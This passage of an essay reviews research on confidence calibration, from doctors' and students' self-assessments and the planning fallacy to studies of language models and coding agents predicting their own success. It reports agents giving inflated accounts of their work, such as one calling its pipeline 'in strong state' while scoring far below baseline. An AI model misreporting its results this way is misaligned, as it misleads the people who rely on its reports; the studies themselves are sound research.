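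Narrower questions are not always better, either. Davis and colleagues include a study in which 12 residents assessed a patient for dementia and then rated their own performance. Their ratings matched the observers' on 6 of 7 general items and on none of 17 specific ones. With only 12 people this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a long checklist will produce better self-reports. Eva and Regehr's volunteers did reasonably well at choosing between whole subject areas, which is broader than judging one answer but narrower than judging overall ability. Fraundorf and colleagues treat the right level of detail as an open question and suggest asking the same doctors about medicine in general, about a topic such as hypertension, and about a single question on hypertension.

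Some researchers disagree with Eva and Regehr and think overconfidence is the more serious problem for doctors, who often never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Fraundorf and colleagues think both abilities matter. Designers of a calibration programme don't have to settle the disagreement, because asking for a probability on each piece of work measures both abilities, whereas a single global rating can at best reveal overconfidence.

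### Whose difficulty does confidence track?

Confidence in a single answer may still tell us less about the person than it seems to. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, ran 16 experiments with two-choice questions. On questions that most people got right, people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. On questions that most people got wrong, they were more confident when they were wrong. Ordinary sets of questions contain more that most people get right, so people look good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their confidence in a choice is more closely related to how many other people would make the same choice than to whether it is correct.

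A language model's confidence might similarly reflect how hard a question looks to models in general, and little about the particular model. The usual measures would miss this, as a made-up example shows. Two models attempt 100 tasks. Both solve the same 40 and fail the same 40. Of the remaining 20, each model solves 10 that the other fails. Suppose both report high confidence on the first 40, low confidence on the second 40 and medium confidence on the last 20. Each model then has an AUC of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. But their confidence doesn't show which model would solve each of the last 20 tasks, the only ones where the choice of model matters.

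Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 real models for "individuated metacognition", by which they mean an ability to judge one's own chances on a particular question, without trying to answer it, that goes beyond knowing which questions are hard for everyone. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the questions came from six tests of facts, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each model had to judge its own ability with a yes or no. Some prompts asked the model, before it tried the question, whether it could answer without some extra material. Others told the model that it had answered correctly with the material and asked whether it could have done so without it.

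Moran and Whiting began with a factor analysis, which checks whether many sets of answers reflect a few common influences. It assumes that a model answers yes when its hidden level of confidence crosses a threshold, and estimates how strongly these levels are correlated between each pair of models. On the factual questions, a single common factor accounted for about 55% of the variation. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. Moran and Whiting treat the results on mathematics and programming as exploratory because the statistical assumptions did not hold there.

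The shared sense of difficulty was also not very accurate. On the factual questions, its correlation with how hard the questions were for the models was 0.59. When Moran and Whiting kept only the questions on which the models disagreed substantially, the correlation fell to 0.23. Most of the apparent accuracy came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong.

Their most direct test compared models in pairs to see whether a model that said it could answer a question did better on it than one that said it couldn't. They measured this with a correlation that would be zero if the difference in confidence carried no information. The average was 0.037 on the factual questions, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on an easier mathematics test. When they compared models of similar overall accuracy, the correlation disappeared except on the easier mathematics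 test. There, models trained to reason at length had often solved the problem before saying whether they could, which made their confidence informative.

Moran and Whiting also took one or two models per test, asked each the confidence question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers to predict which questions the model would get right. They compared these predictions with the average answer of all the models, and with a crude classifier based on the question and on counts of things like hedges ("maybe") and self-corrections ("wait") in the model's reasoning about its confidence. The table gives the AUC of each.

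| Test | Model | Its own answers | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Facts | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

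The average of all the models' answers predicted a model's success at least about as well as the model's own answers did, and usually better. This doesn't prove that the models lack self-knowledge, since an average of 20 noisy judges can beat one judge who knows something the others don't. The paired comparisons are stronger evidence, and together they support Moran and Whiting's conclusion that a model's estimate of difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as its own.

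The most important limitation of this study is that Moran and Whiting didn't ask any model whether an answer it had just finished was right. They also recorded only a yes or no, so a model that is 55% sure counts the same as one that is 99% sure. Removing the extra material may have left some questions unanswerable. The models are behind the leading ones of late 2026, and Moran and Whiting cite experiments by Binder and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than outside observers could.

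### Wording the question for a model

Asking a model how good it is at fixing bugs works poorly for much the same reason as asking a surgeon about their overall skill. Across the 20 models, average confidence was only weakly related to average accuracy. Models that answered yes more readily than others on one test tended to do so on other tests too, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. The answer to a question about overall ability would therefore depend heavily on the model's general readiness to answer yes, so a developer who wants the success rate would do better to measure it.

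"Could you fix this bug?" is a narrower question, but Moran and Whiting's results suggest that the reply is mostly an estimate of how hard the bug looks. If only one model is available, a decent estimate of difficulty can still help the user decide which tasks to check. It is a bad basis for choosing which model gets each task, because the most confident model may just be the one that answers yes most readily.

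It is better to ask about the work itself, as in "What is the probability that this patch passes the tests?" After an attempt, the model can draw on how it went, and the attempt does contain relevant information. On the scientific programming test, a crude classifier given the question and the model's attempt reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 for the model's own yes-or-no answers before the attempt. But the model may not use that information well when asked. Even when both models in a pair were the kind that solved the mathematics problems before stating their confidence, the difference in their confidence didn't reliably predict which would do better.

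Developers can test whether a model's confidence reflects self-knowledge by asking a second model to rate the same finished work. If the second model's ratings separate good patches from bad ones just as well, the first model's confidence contains no detectable self-knowledge, and developers can use whichever rating is more accurate.

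## Asking before, during or after the work

Anyone who asks for a probability on each piece of work also has to decide when to ask. Prospective confidence is a probability stated before attempting the task, and retrospective confidence is one stated after answering or finishing the work.

Before she starts, an analyst can judge her chance of answering a question correctly only from its wording, how hard such questions usually are and how well she has been doing lately. Halfway through, she also knows whether her approach is making progress. When she has finished, she can look at her answer, she knows how much effort it took, and she may have noticed a mistake. She still has everything she knew at the start, so her last estimate should be her best. In simple experiments on people, it usually is. The evidence is mixed for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks through many actions,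 such as reading files and running commands.

### Evidence that arrives after the answer

Many psychologists describe a decision as a build-up of evidence. Suppose someone has to press a key to say which of two circles contains more dots.

1. She takes in evidence for each side until one is far enough ahead, then presses the key.
2. Her brain goes on processing what she saw while her finger moves, and afterwards.
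3. If the late evidence agrees with her choice, she becomes more confident. If it disagrees, she becomes less confident and may realise that she pressed the wrong key.
4. She also notices how long she took. A slow decision suggests a close call, so she lowers her confidence.

Confidence ratings can reflect evidence that arrives after a choice only if people give them after choosing. On a rival view, people base their confidence on exactly the evidence they used to choose, so it shouldn't matter whether they rate it just before or just after responding.

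Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, tested the two views on 97 volunteers, who had 20 seconds to work on an anagram. A word then flashed for about a third of a second, and they had to say whether it was the solution. Half the words were solutions and the rest were near misses, such as TOASTER for an anagram of SENATOR. One group rated its confidence after answering, on a four-step scale from "I am guessing" to "I am very confident". A second group gave the rating after seeing the word but before answering, and a third before seeing the word.

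The researchers analysed the 86 people who did clearly better than chance and varied their ratings. In the group that rated after answering, each step up the scale multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.9. The figure was 1.5 for those who rated after seeing the word but before answering, and 1.3 for those who rated before seeing it. People who said afterwards that they had guessed were right about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Those who said before seeing the word that they would be guessing were right about 65% of the time.

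The first two groups had both seen the word, so the difference between them is the best evidence that responding itself adds information. But this result is less certain than the other, because it only just reached significance on a one-sided test. The worded scale, like those in much of the research on doctors, also can't reveal overconfidence.

In *Metacognition about the past and future*, Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016) had the same people judge their confidence both before and after making a choice. The analysis covers 39 people, who each decided 200 times which of two circles held more dots. The researchers set the difficulty for each person so that they would get about 70% right. After every choice, people gave a probability that they were right, and before every fifth choice they also gave a probability that they would get it right. A proper scoring rule determined their pay,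 so they earned the most by reporting their confidence honestly.

The prospective ratings didn't distinguish correct trials from incorrect ones, with an average AUC indistinguishable from 0.5. The retrospective ratings did so significantly better and had a lower calibration error. But people were overconfident in both, and the amount of overconfidence didn't differ significantly. Those who were more overconfident beforehand also tended to be more overconfident afterwards (a correlation of 0.43). When people predicted the next trial, they relied mostly on how confident they had felt over the last few trials, and less on how often they had been right.

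This was a hard test for prospective confidence. Every trial was equally difficult and people made their predictions before seeing the dots, so they had almost no information to distinguish one trial from another. The sensible strategy was to give their own success rate every time. Someone who has read a description of a software bug has much more information on which to base a prediction.

A newer experiment has the same weakness but adds a useful distinction. Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, had 26 people look for a faint target in a display. People's retrospective ratings rose and fell with their accuracy, but their prospective ratings showed no reliable link to it. People with higher average prospective confidence still got more right, so the predictions gave some information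 about who would do well, but little or none about when each person would do well. Participants were underconfident in both kinds of rating.

Language models also tend to judge their answers somewhat better after giving them than before. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models for their probability of being correct before and after each answer. The gain was largest for the two commercial models on mathematics, where AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.21. The open models' AUC on mathematics rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. On logic questions, the commercial models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better before they answered.

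### Commitment to one's own answer

Workers who have finished a task have more evidence about how well they did, but they may stay overconfident because they also have an answer to defend. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected in *Reasons for Confidence* that people who have picked an answer look for reasons it is right and neglect reasons it might be wrong.

In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten two-choice questions in the usual way. For ten more questions, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option before choosing. Their calibration was markedly better on the second set, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in ratings of 90% or more.

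In the second, simpler experiment, another 200 people picked an answer, wrote one or two reasons and then gave a probability. Those who wrote one reason supporting their answer were no better calibrated than before, presumably because they had already been thinking of such reasons. Those who wrote one reason against it improved significantly. Those who wrote one of each did not improve significantly despite doing more work, so extra effort can't explain the result. Their opposing reasons often only qualified their supporting ones. Real counterarguments were hard to find, and 11 people in the group asked only for an opposing reason wrote mostly supporting reasons instead. The researchers excluded those 11, but the improvement was still significant with them included.

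People in the first experiment had also rated how strong each reason was. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and at −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. So people were about as confident in an answer after writing a strong objection to it as after writing a weak one. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections made people less sure in general. That would reduce overconfidence without helping anyone tell good answers from bad ones.

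Models can also stick to an answer they have already given. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. They then gave it advice supposedly from another model and asked for a final answer. The final answer differed from the first 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid the first answer, and 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed it. Some of that difference is chance, since a model that can't see its first answer may pick differently the second time. But seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, as measured from its token probabilities.

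The same thing can happen over a long task. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research problems, one agent wrote that its "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. Agents with poor results tended to blame the settings or too little training time, and seldom questioned their original approach.

### Coding agents at all three moments

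Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for estimates before, during and after the same work. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic software problems that each require changes to about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted them. Separate copies of each model then estimated the chance that its attempt would succeed:

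- Before the work, a copy read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything.
- During the work, a copy saw the run so far when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete.
- After the work, a copy saw the finished patch and the changed code.
- In a variant of the last condition, the prompt told the copy to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

After the work, the copies predicted success rates of 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. The actual rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Estimates made before the work were no lower overall, and Gemini's averaged 99%.

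| Model | Calibration error: before | After | After a bug search | AUC: before | After | After a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models discriminated slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review after it, which is the opposite of the human result. The difference could easily be chance. The 95% interval for GPT's AUC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. The same pattern in all three models is suggestive, but they all worked on the same 100 tasks.

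Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible patch can distract a reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in another program. A copy of the agent that saw the patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

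However, the copy that judged the finished patch wasn't shown the run that produced it. It had no information about how long the work had taken or what had gone wrong, which is the evidence that should make retrospective confidence more accurate. Its position was closer to that of a colleague reviewing a patch than a worker looking back. The study is therefore only weak evidence against asking the worker afterwards, but it is good evidence that a reviewer who sees only the patch will be too confident that it is correct.

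In a check on 25 patches, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's (74% against 51% when GPT reviewed, 91% against 72% when Gemini did), so the reviewers weren't simply favouring their own model's work.

### Lowering every estimate or only the wrong ones

The bug search reduced calibration error for all three models. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 0.7 probability of being correct, and the bug search cut that to 45%. But when a model fails most of its tasks, anything that lowers all its estimates will improve its calibration, even if it finds no bugs. The bug search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

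Suppose a reviewer's estimates average 80% for patches that work and 70% for patches that fail. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate leaves the gap at 10 points, and the employer could have done that without a second review. If the second review instead lowers the estimates by 10 points for working patches and 30 for failing ones, the gap grows to 30 points because the reviewer has learned something about which patches are bad.

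To check which of these had happened, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted each patch's estimate after a bug search from its ordinary estimate. They then averaged the drop separately for patches that worked and patches that failed.

| Model | Drop on working patches (points) | Drop on failing patches (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 |

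The bug search lowered GPT's estimates for passing and failing patches alike. A standard statistical correction of its ordinary estimates gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But with an AUC of only 0.58, the corrected estimates must stay close to 35%, so they are little help in judging any particular patch. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on failing patches and AUC rose, as we would expect if the search had found real bugs. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Gemini had only 22 successes to compare.

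The test is worth running on any remedy for overconfidence, including asking for reasons against. It should go with a check on AUC, because the reviewer's ranking of individual patches can change even when the two average drops in confidence are equal.

The estimates during the work mostly failed the same test. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But both models' estimates fell on successful and failed runs alike, and the averages for the two kinds of run stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more on runs that went on to succeed, so stopping the runs it had come to doubt would have discarded successful work as well as failures. Gemini was a partial exception, whose AUC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second.

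### Later models

Developers have since replaced all three models. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 89% of a different set of coding tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 84%. A model that succeeds that often can't be 40 points overconfident, even if it reports 100% confidence on every task, so we shouldn't assume that newer models have gaps as large as those Kaddour and colleagues found. The closest later tests differ in design, and their results conflict on how much a model can tell from a finished run.

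King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) report the more discouraging result in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the full record of runs by three other models and asked how likely each run was to have succeeded, but seeing the whole run didn't help much. GPT-5.6 Sol's AUC was 0.57 on coding tasks. On office tasks such as updating company records, where the agents succeeded 39% of the time, its AUC was 0.50 and its calibration error was 0.58.

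King and colleagues got better estimates by having a model break "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, such as "the bug is gone" and "nothing else broke", give each a probability, and multiply them. On the office tasks, this cut GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration error to 0.24 and raised its AUC to 0.67. With a smaller model, Qwen-3.8 27B, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.13, but AUC rose only from 0.60 to 0.62. Multiplying probabilities lowers the result (five claims at 90% give 59%), so much of Qwen's improvement may again come from lowering every estimate.

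Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found that retrospective confidence was much better when agents rated their own work as they went along. Five open models searched the web to answer difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. Their confidence at the final step distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.85. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher on right answers and 6 points lower on wrong ones. The agents were still badly overconfident. Their final confidence averaged 65%, but only about 31% of their answers were right.

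Halfway through, AUC was no higher than 0.60. Li and colleagues think this is because agents keep changing direction. On one set of questions, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and a low rating for a line of search that the agent later drops is weak evidence about its final answer. Changes were rarer on command-line tasks, where an early mistake can damage files that the agent needs later. On those tasks, the three models tested had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end.

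These agents were looking back on their own work, unlike the reviewers in the other two studies, and that may be why they did better. The difference in tasks may also explain it. An agent that has found a candidate answer on the web can check it against each clue in the question, and an agent at a command line can run its program and see what happens. None of these experiments separates the two explanations.

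An agent can also get a high AUC by identifying which tasks are hard, as Moran and Whiting's results suggest. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which compares successful and failed attempts at the same task after the same number of steps. An agent will score above 0.5 on this measure only if it can detect when an attempt is going badly.

### Choosing the moment

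Deciding whether to give a model a task, or predicting when it will finish, requires an estimate made before the work starts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models predicted their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. All of them overestimated their success, but most tended to give higher estimates for the tasks they went on to solve.

Developers can use confidence estimates made during the work to decide whether to stop a run, but they should first test those estimates on the same kind of work. In the web-search runs, Li and colleagues flagged every run in which confidence was below 80% halfway through. Of the flagged runs, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs, so the flag was hardly better than stopping runs at random. When they flagged runs at the end instead, 95% of the flagged runs had failed, but the flag caught only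 46% of the failures. Letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low produced more right answers than interrupting it, for a similar number of steps.

The best choice for deciding whether to accept finished work is a retrospective estimate from the agent that did it, made with the record of the run still in its context. The prompt should ask for reasons the work might be wrong before it asks for the estimate. It shouldn't ask for reasons on both sides, given the results for people who wrote one reason for and one against. The estimates will probably still be too high, so the developer should also correct them using the model's track record.

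Prospective estimates are also worth collecting, at least for a while, to see whether doing the work improves the model's discrimination. The prospective estimate mustn't influence the retrospective one. For this reason, Fleming and colleagues discarded every retrospective rating that followed a prospective one on the same trial. A developer can instead get the prospective estimate from a separate copy of the model, so that the agent doing the work never sees it.

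## Predicting when and whether one's own task will be finished

People usually underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer than planned. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

The name "planning fallacy" comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense on correcting experts' forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky observed that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long their projects will take, despite long experience of missing their own schedules. Engineers had made the same mistake about repairs to power stations. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but they noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalised for it.

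### The inside view and the outside view

Their explanation was that people predict by thinking through the steps of their plan, an approach now called the inside view. A building will be finished on time if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Each problem is unlikely, so the planner ignores it. But if ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of delaying the job, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. Adding slack seldom fixes this, because people stay too close to their first estimate.

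Someone taking the outside view estimates how long a project will take from how long similar projects usually take, without considering how this particular plan might fail. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people neglect the outside view most when they know a case in detail or are closely involved in it, because the case then seems unique. Most people estimating their own work are in this position.

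In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 Canadian students who were finishing a thesis to predict when they would submit it. The students also predicted when they would submit it if everything went as well as it possibly could, and if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
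| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Their best guesses still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who predicted a later date tended to finish later. The guesses were much better at distinguishing earlier finishers from later ones than at predicting the average time.

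In a second study, students named tasks they meant to finish within a week and said how sure they were of meeting their own predicted times. For academic projects, they were 74% sure and finished 37% on time. For other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, they were 70% sure and finished 43% on time. These gaps of 37 and 27 points are far larger than the 10 points of overconfidence that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found on general-knowledge questions.

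When a third group thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go to plan, while only 3% were about possible future problems and 7% about past experience. They could remember earlier projects that had run late, but they tended to blame temporary or one-off causes more for their own delays than for a friend's.

### Remembering the past without using it

Buehler and colleagues tested whether reminding people when they had finished past tasks would improve their predictions. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual pattern and described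 how that might happen.

| Group | Days predicted | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error in either direction (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Linked the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past made no significant difference by itself. Students who had just reported that they normally finished about a day before the deadline still predicted that this time would be different. Linking the past to the present task removed the overall bias but didn't make the predictions more accurate, because some students became too pessimistic and balanced out those who were still too optimistic. The bug search that Kaddour and colleagues tried on coding agents raised a similar doubt.

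It's also unclear whether thinking about the past was what helped. The third group had to imagine the work going more slowly than they planned, and that alone might have made them more cautious, as writing down a reason against an answer did for people in Koriat and colleagues' experiments.

Other people didn't predict more accurately. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 more students to predict when members of the first group would finish. These observers paid more attention to the past and to possible obstacles, but they predicted 8.5 days on average, and the actual average was 6.8. Their average error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students doing the work, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

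### Software estimates and the size of the task

Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects in 2003 and found that 60 to 80% of projects ran over their estimates, by 30 to 40% on average. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, Shore (2026) writes from consulting experience that software teams are nearly always over-optimistic, and that the exceptions are usually padding their estimates for political reasons.

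Jørgensen and other researchers have objected that people often overestimate how long short tasks will take, though they often underestimate long ones. Some of this pattern is the same regression to the mean that complicates the hard-easy effect. If researchers sort projects by how long they actually took, the "long" group contains many that had bad luck, so estimates for that group look too low. In 2012 Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham showed that percentage overruns rose with project size in studies that measured size by actual cost, but did not rise, and sometimes fell, in studies that measured it by estimated cost.

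A rule like "add 40% to everything" is risky because it may be right for a team's month-long projects and wrong for its one-hour fixes. Forecasters should group their records by something they know in advance, such as the estimate itself, since they don't know the actual duration when they make the forecast.

### Correcting a forecast with a reference class

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine the inside and outside views. Their example is an editor predicting the sales of a novel.

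1. Choose a reference class, which is a set of similar cases with known outcomes. Here it is other novels of the same type.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. These novels sell 4,000 copies on average, and the editor also needs to know how widely sales vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for this case. The manuscript is impressive, and the editor guesses 12,000.
4. Estimate how well such impressions predict outcomes. If the editor can say which of two novels will sell more 80% of the time, the index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. It is 0 for someone who is right half the time and 1 for someone who is always right.
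5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

The fourth step sets the weight given to each view. The forecast should be 4,000 for every novel if impressions have no predictive value, and should remain 12,000 for this one if they predict perfectly. The index is a rough substitute for the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If both were normally distributed, judging about 80% of pairs correctly would imply a correlation of about 0.81 and a forecast of nearly 10,500. A forecaster with good records should calculate the correlation directly.

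The procedure also works for completion times. Suppose a team plans a 20-day project, and its earlier projects took 1.6 times as long as planned on average. The new plan looks as solid as the best tenth of the earlier plans, and the tenth of earlier projects with the smallest overruns took 1.1 times as long as planned. The team has been right 70% of the time when guessing which of two projects would overrun more, so the index is 0.4. The corrected multiple is 1.6 + 0.4 × (1.1 − 1.6) = 1.4, which gives a forecast of 28 days. Kahneman and Tversky suggested working with overruns rather than days when projects seem too different to compare.

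They gave a similar correction for ranges. Under standard statistical assumptions, if forecasts correlate with outcomes at 0.4, the 90% range for a single project should be 92% as wide as the range for the whole class, so a moderately informative plan justifies only a slightly narrower range than no plan. Many of their students were surprised that the range narrows so little.

Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically tested the procedure, and Buehler and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. The students in Buehler and colleagues' research finished much earlier than they remembered usually finishing, so those who relied heavily on their memories would have been too pessimistic.

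### Choosing the reference class

The procedure also depends on which cases count as similar. Suppose a coding agent has solved 35% of 400 past tasks, 12 of 20 in the codebase it is about to work on, and 1 of 4 involving the same module. The outside view could be 35%, 60% or 25%. The broadest class gives the most precise figure (within about 5 points), but it includes many tasks that are nothing like this one. Four tasks in the same module are far too few for a reliable estimate. Kahneman and Tversky described this trade-off for books and favoured a class of intermediate breadth, but gave no rule for finding one.

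This freedom lets people choose the answer they want, because a planner who dislikes the record can always find a reason to exclude the last three projects. For this reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* advises people to ask how long similar projects took and ignore anything special about their own. This advice is harder to abuse, but it discards useful information. The thesis students' best guesses correlated strongly with the outcomes, and giving every student the group's average would have lost the differences those guesses predicted. A safer compromise is to choose the reference class before looking at its outcomes, and to let the forecaster's judgement move the estimate only as far as their past accuracy justifies.

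### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Even after finishing a task, people can misjudge how long it took, and particularly how long it would have taken under other conditions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large projects they knew well. The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on it.

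The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. Like the thesis students, they could tell longer tasks from shorter ones but misjudged something that affected the whole set. Experience didn't correct the error, perhaps because no developer did the same task both with and without AI.

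The slowdown itself is out of date, and METR (2025) already considered people's poor estimates of AI's effect the more robust lesson. METR (2026) ran a larger trial with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten returning developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both intervals included zero. The trial probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to work without AI and 30 to 50% held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This shows how quickly a track record can become outdated, although it compares two models and so doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

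Self-reports remain hard to interpret. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value. They may have corrected or overcorrected their estimates because of the earlier trial, or they may do different work.

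### Models forecasting their own success

The same questions apply to models, but studies so far have mostly covered predictions of whether a model will succeed, not how long it will take. There is some reason to expect models to find such predictions hard. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict features of their own responses and found that the models failed to predict some features of longer responses. If a model makes such predictions by briefly simulating its answer, it may not have enough computation to simulate a long one before it has to reply. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, also found that models were generally poor at predicting their own behaviour, including whether a question would be difficult for them, and that larger or more capable models weren't consistently better.

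In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut tested whether failure makes models more realistic about their abilities. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. Before each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It could see its earlier decisions, its code and the results of the contracts it had accepted, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Each model could solve half the contracts, so accepting all of them or none would earn nothing on average. A perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

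Every model stayed overconfident, still predicting success more than half the time after nine contracts, but some changed their decisions anyway. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half, and its profits rose even though its stated confidence had fallen only somewhat. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions and made roughly no profit. Although it had explicit instructions to use its record, its result resembles that of the students who recalled their past lateness and then made the usual prediction.

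The successful models improved mainly by declining more contracts, and only slightly by getting better at telling which ones they could do. A model that already ranks contracts well can earn more just by lowering its estimates. Suppose it estimates an 85% chance of success on contracts it can do and 65% on those it can't, and accepts anything above 50%. It accepts every contract and earns nothing. If it lowers every estimate by 25 points, it accepts only the contracts it can do.

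The contracts made this easier than real work would. Barkan and colleagues used tasks that either all the original models had solved or all had failed, so a model could have done well with just a sense of which tasks are hard for models in general.

In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software problems and updated their forecasts after every action. Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw average confidence fall in later GPT and Claude models. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which improved discrimination at first. Their confidence then slowly rose on the failing tasks too, and the improvement disappeared. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after finishing than after their first action. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.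 The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these results may not hold for current models.

### An outside view for coding agents

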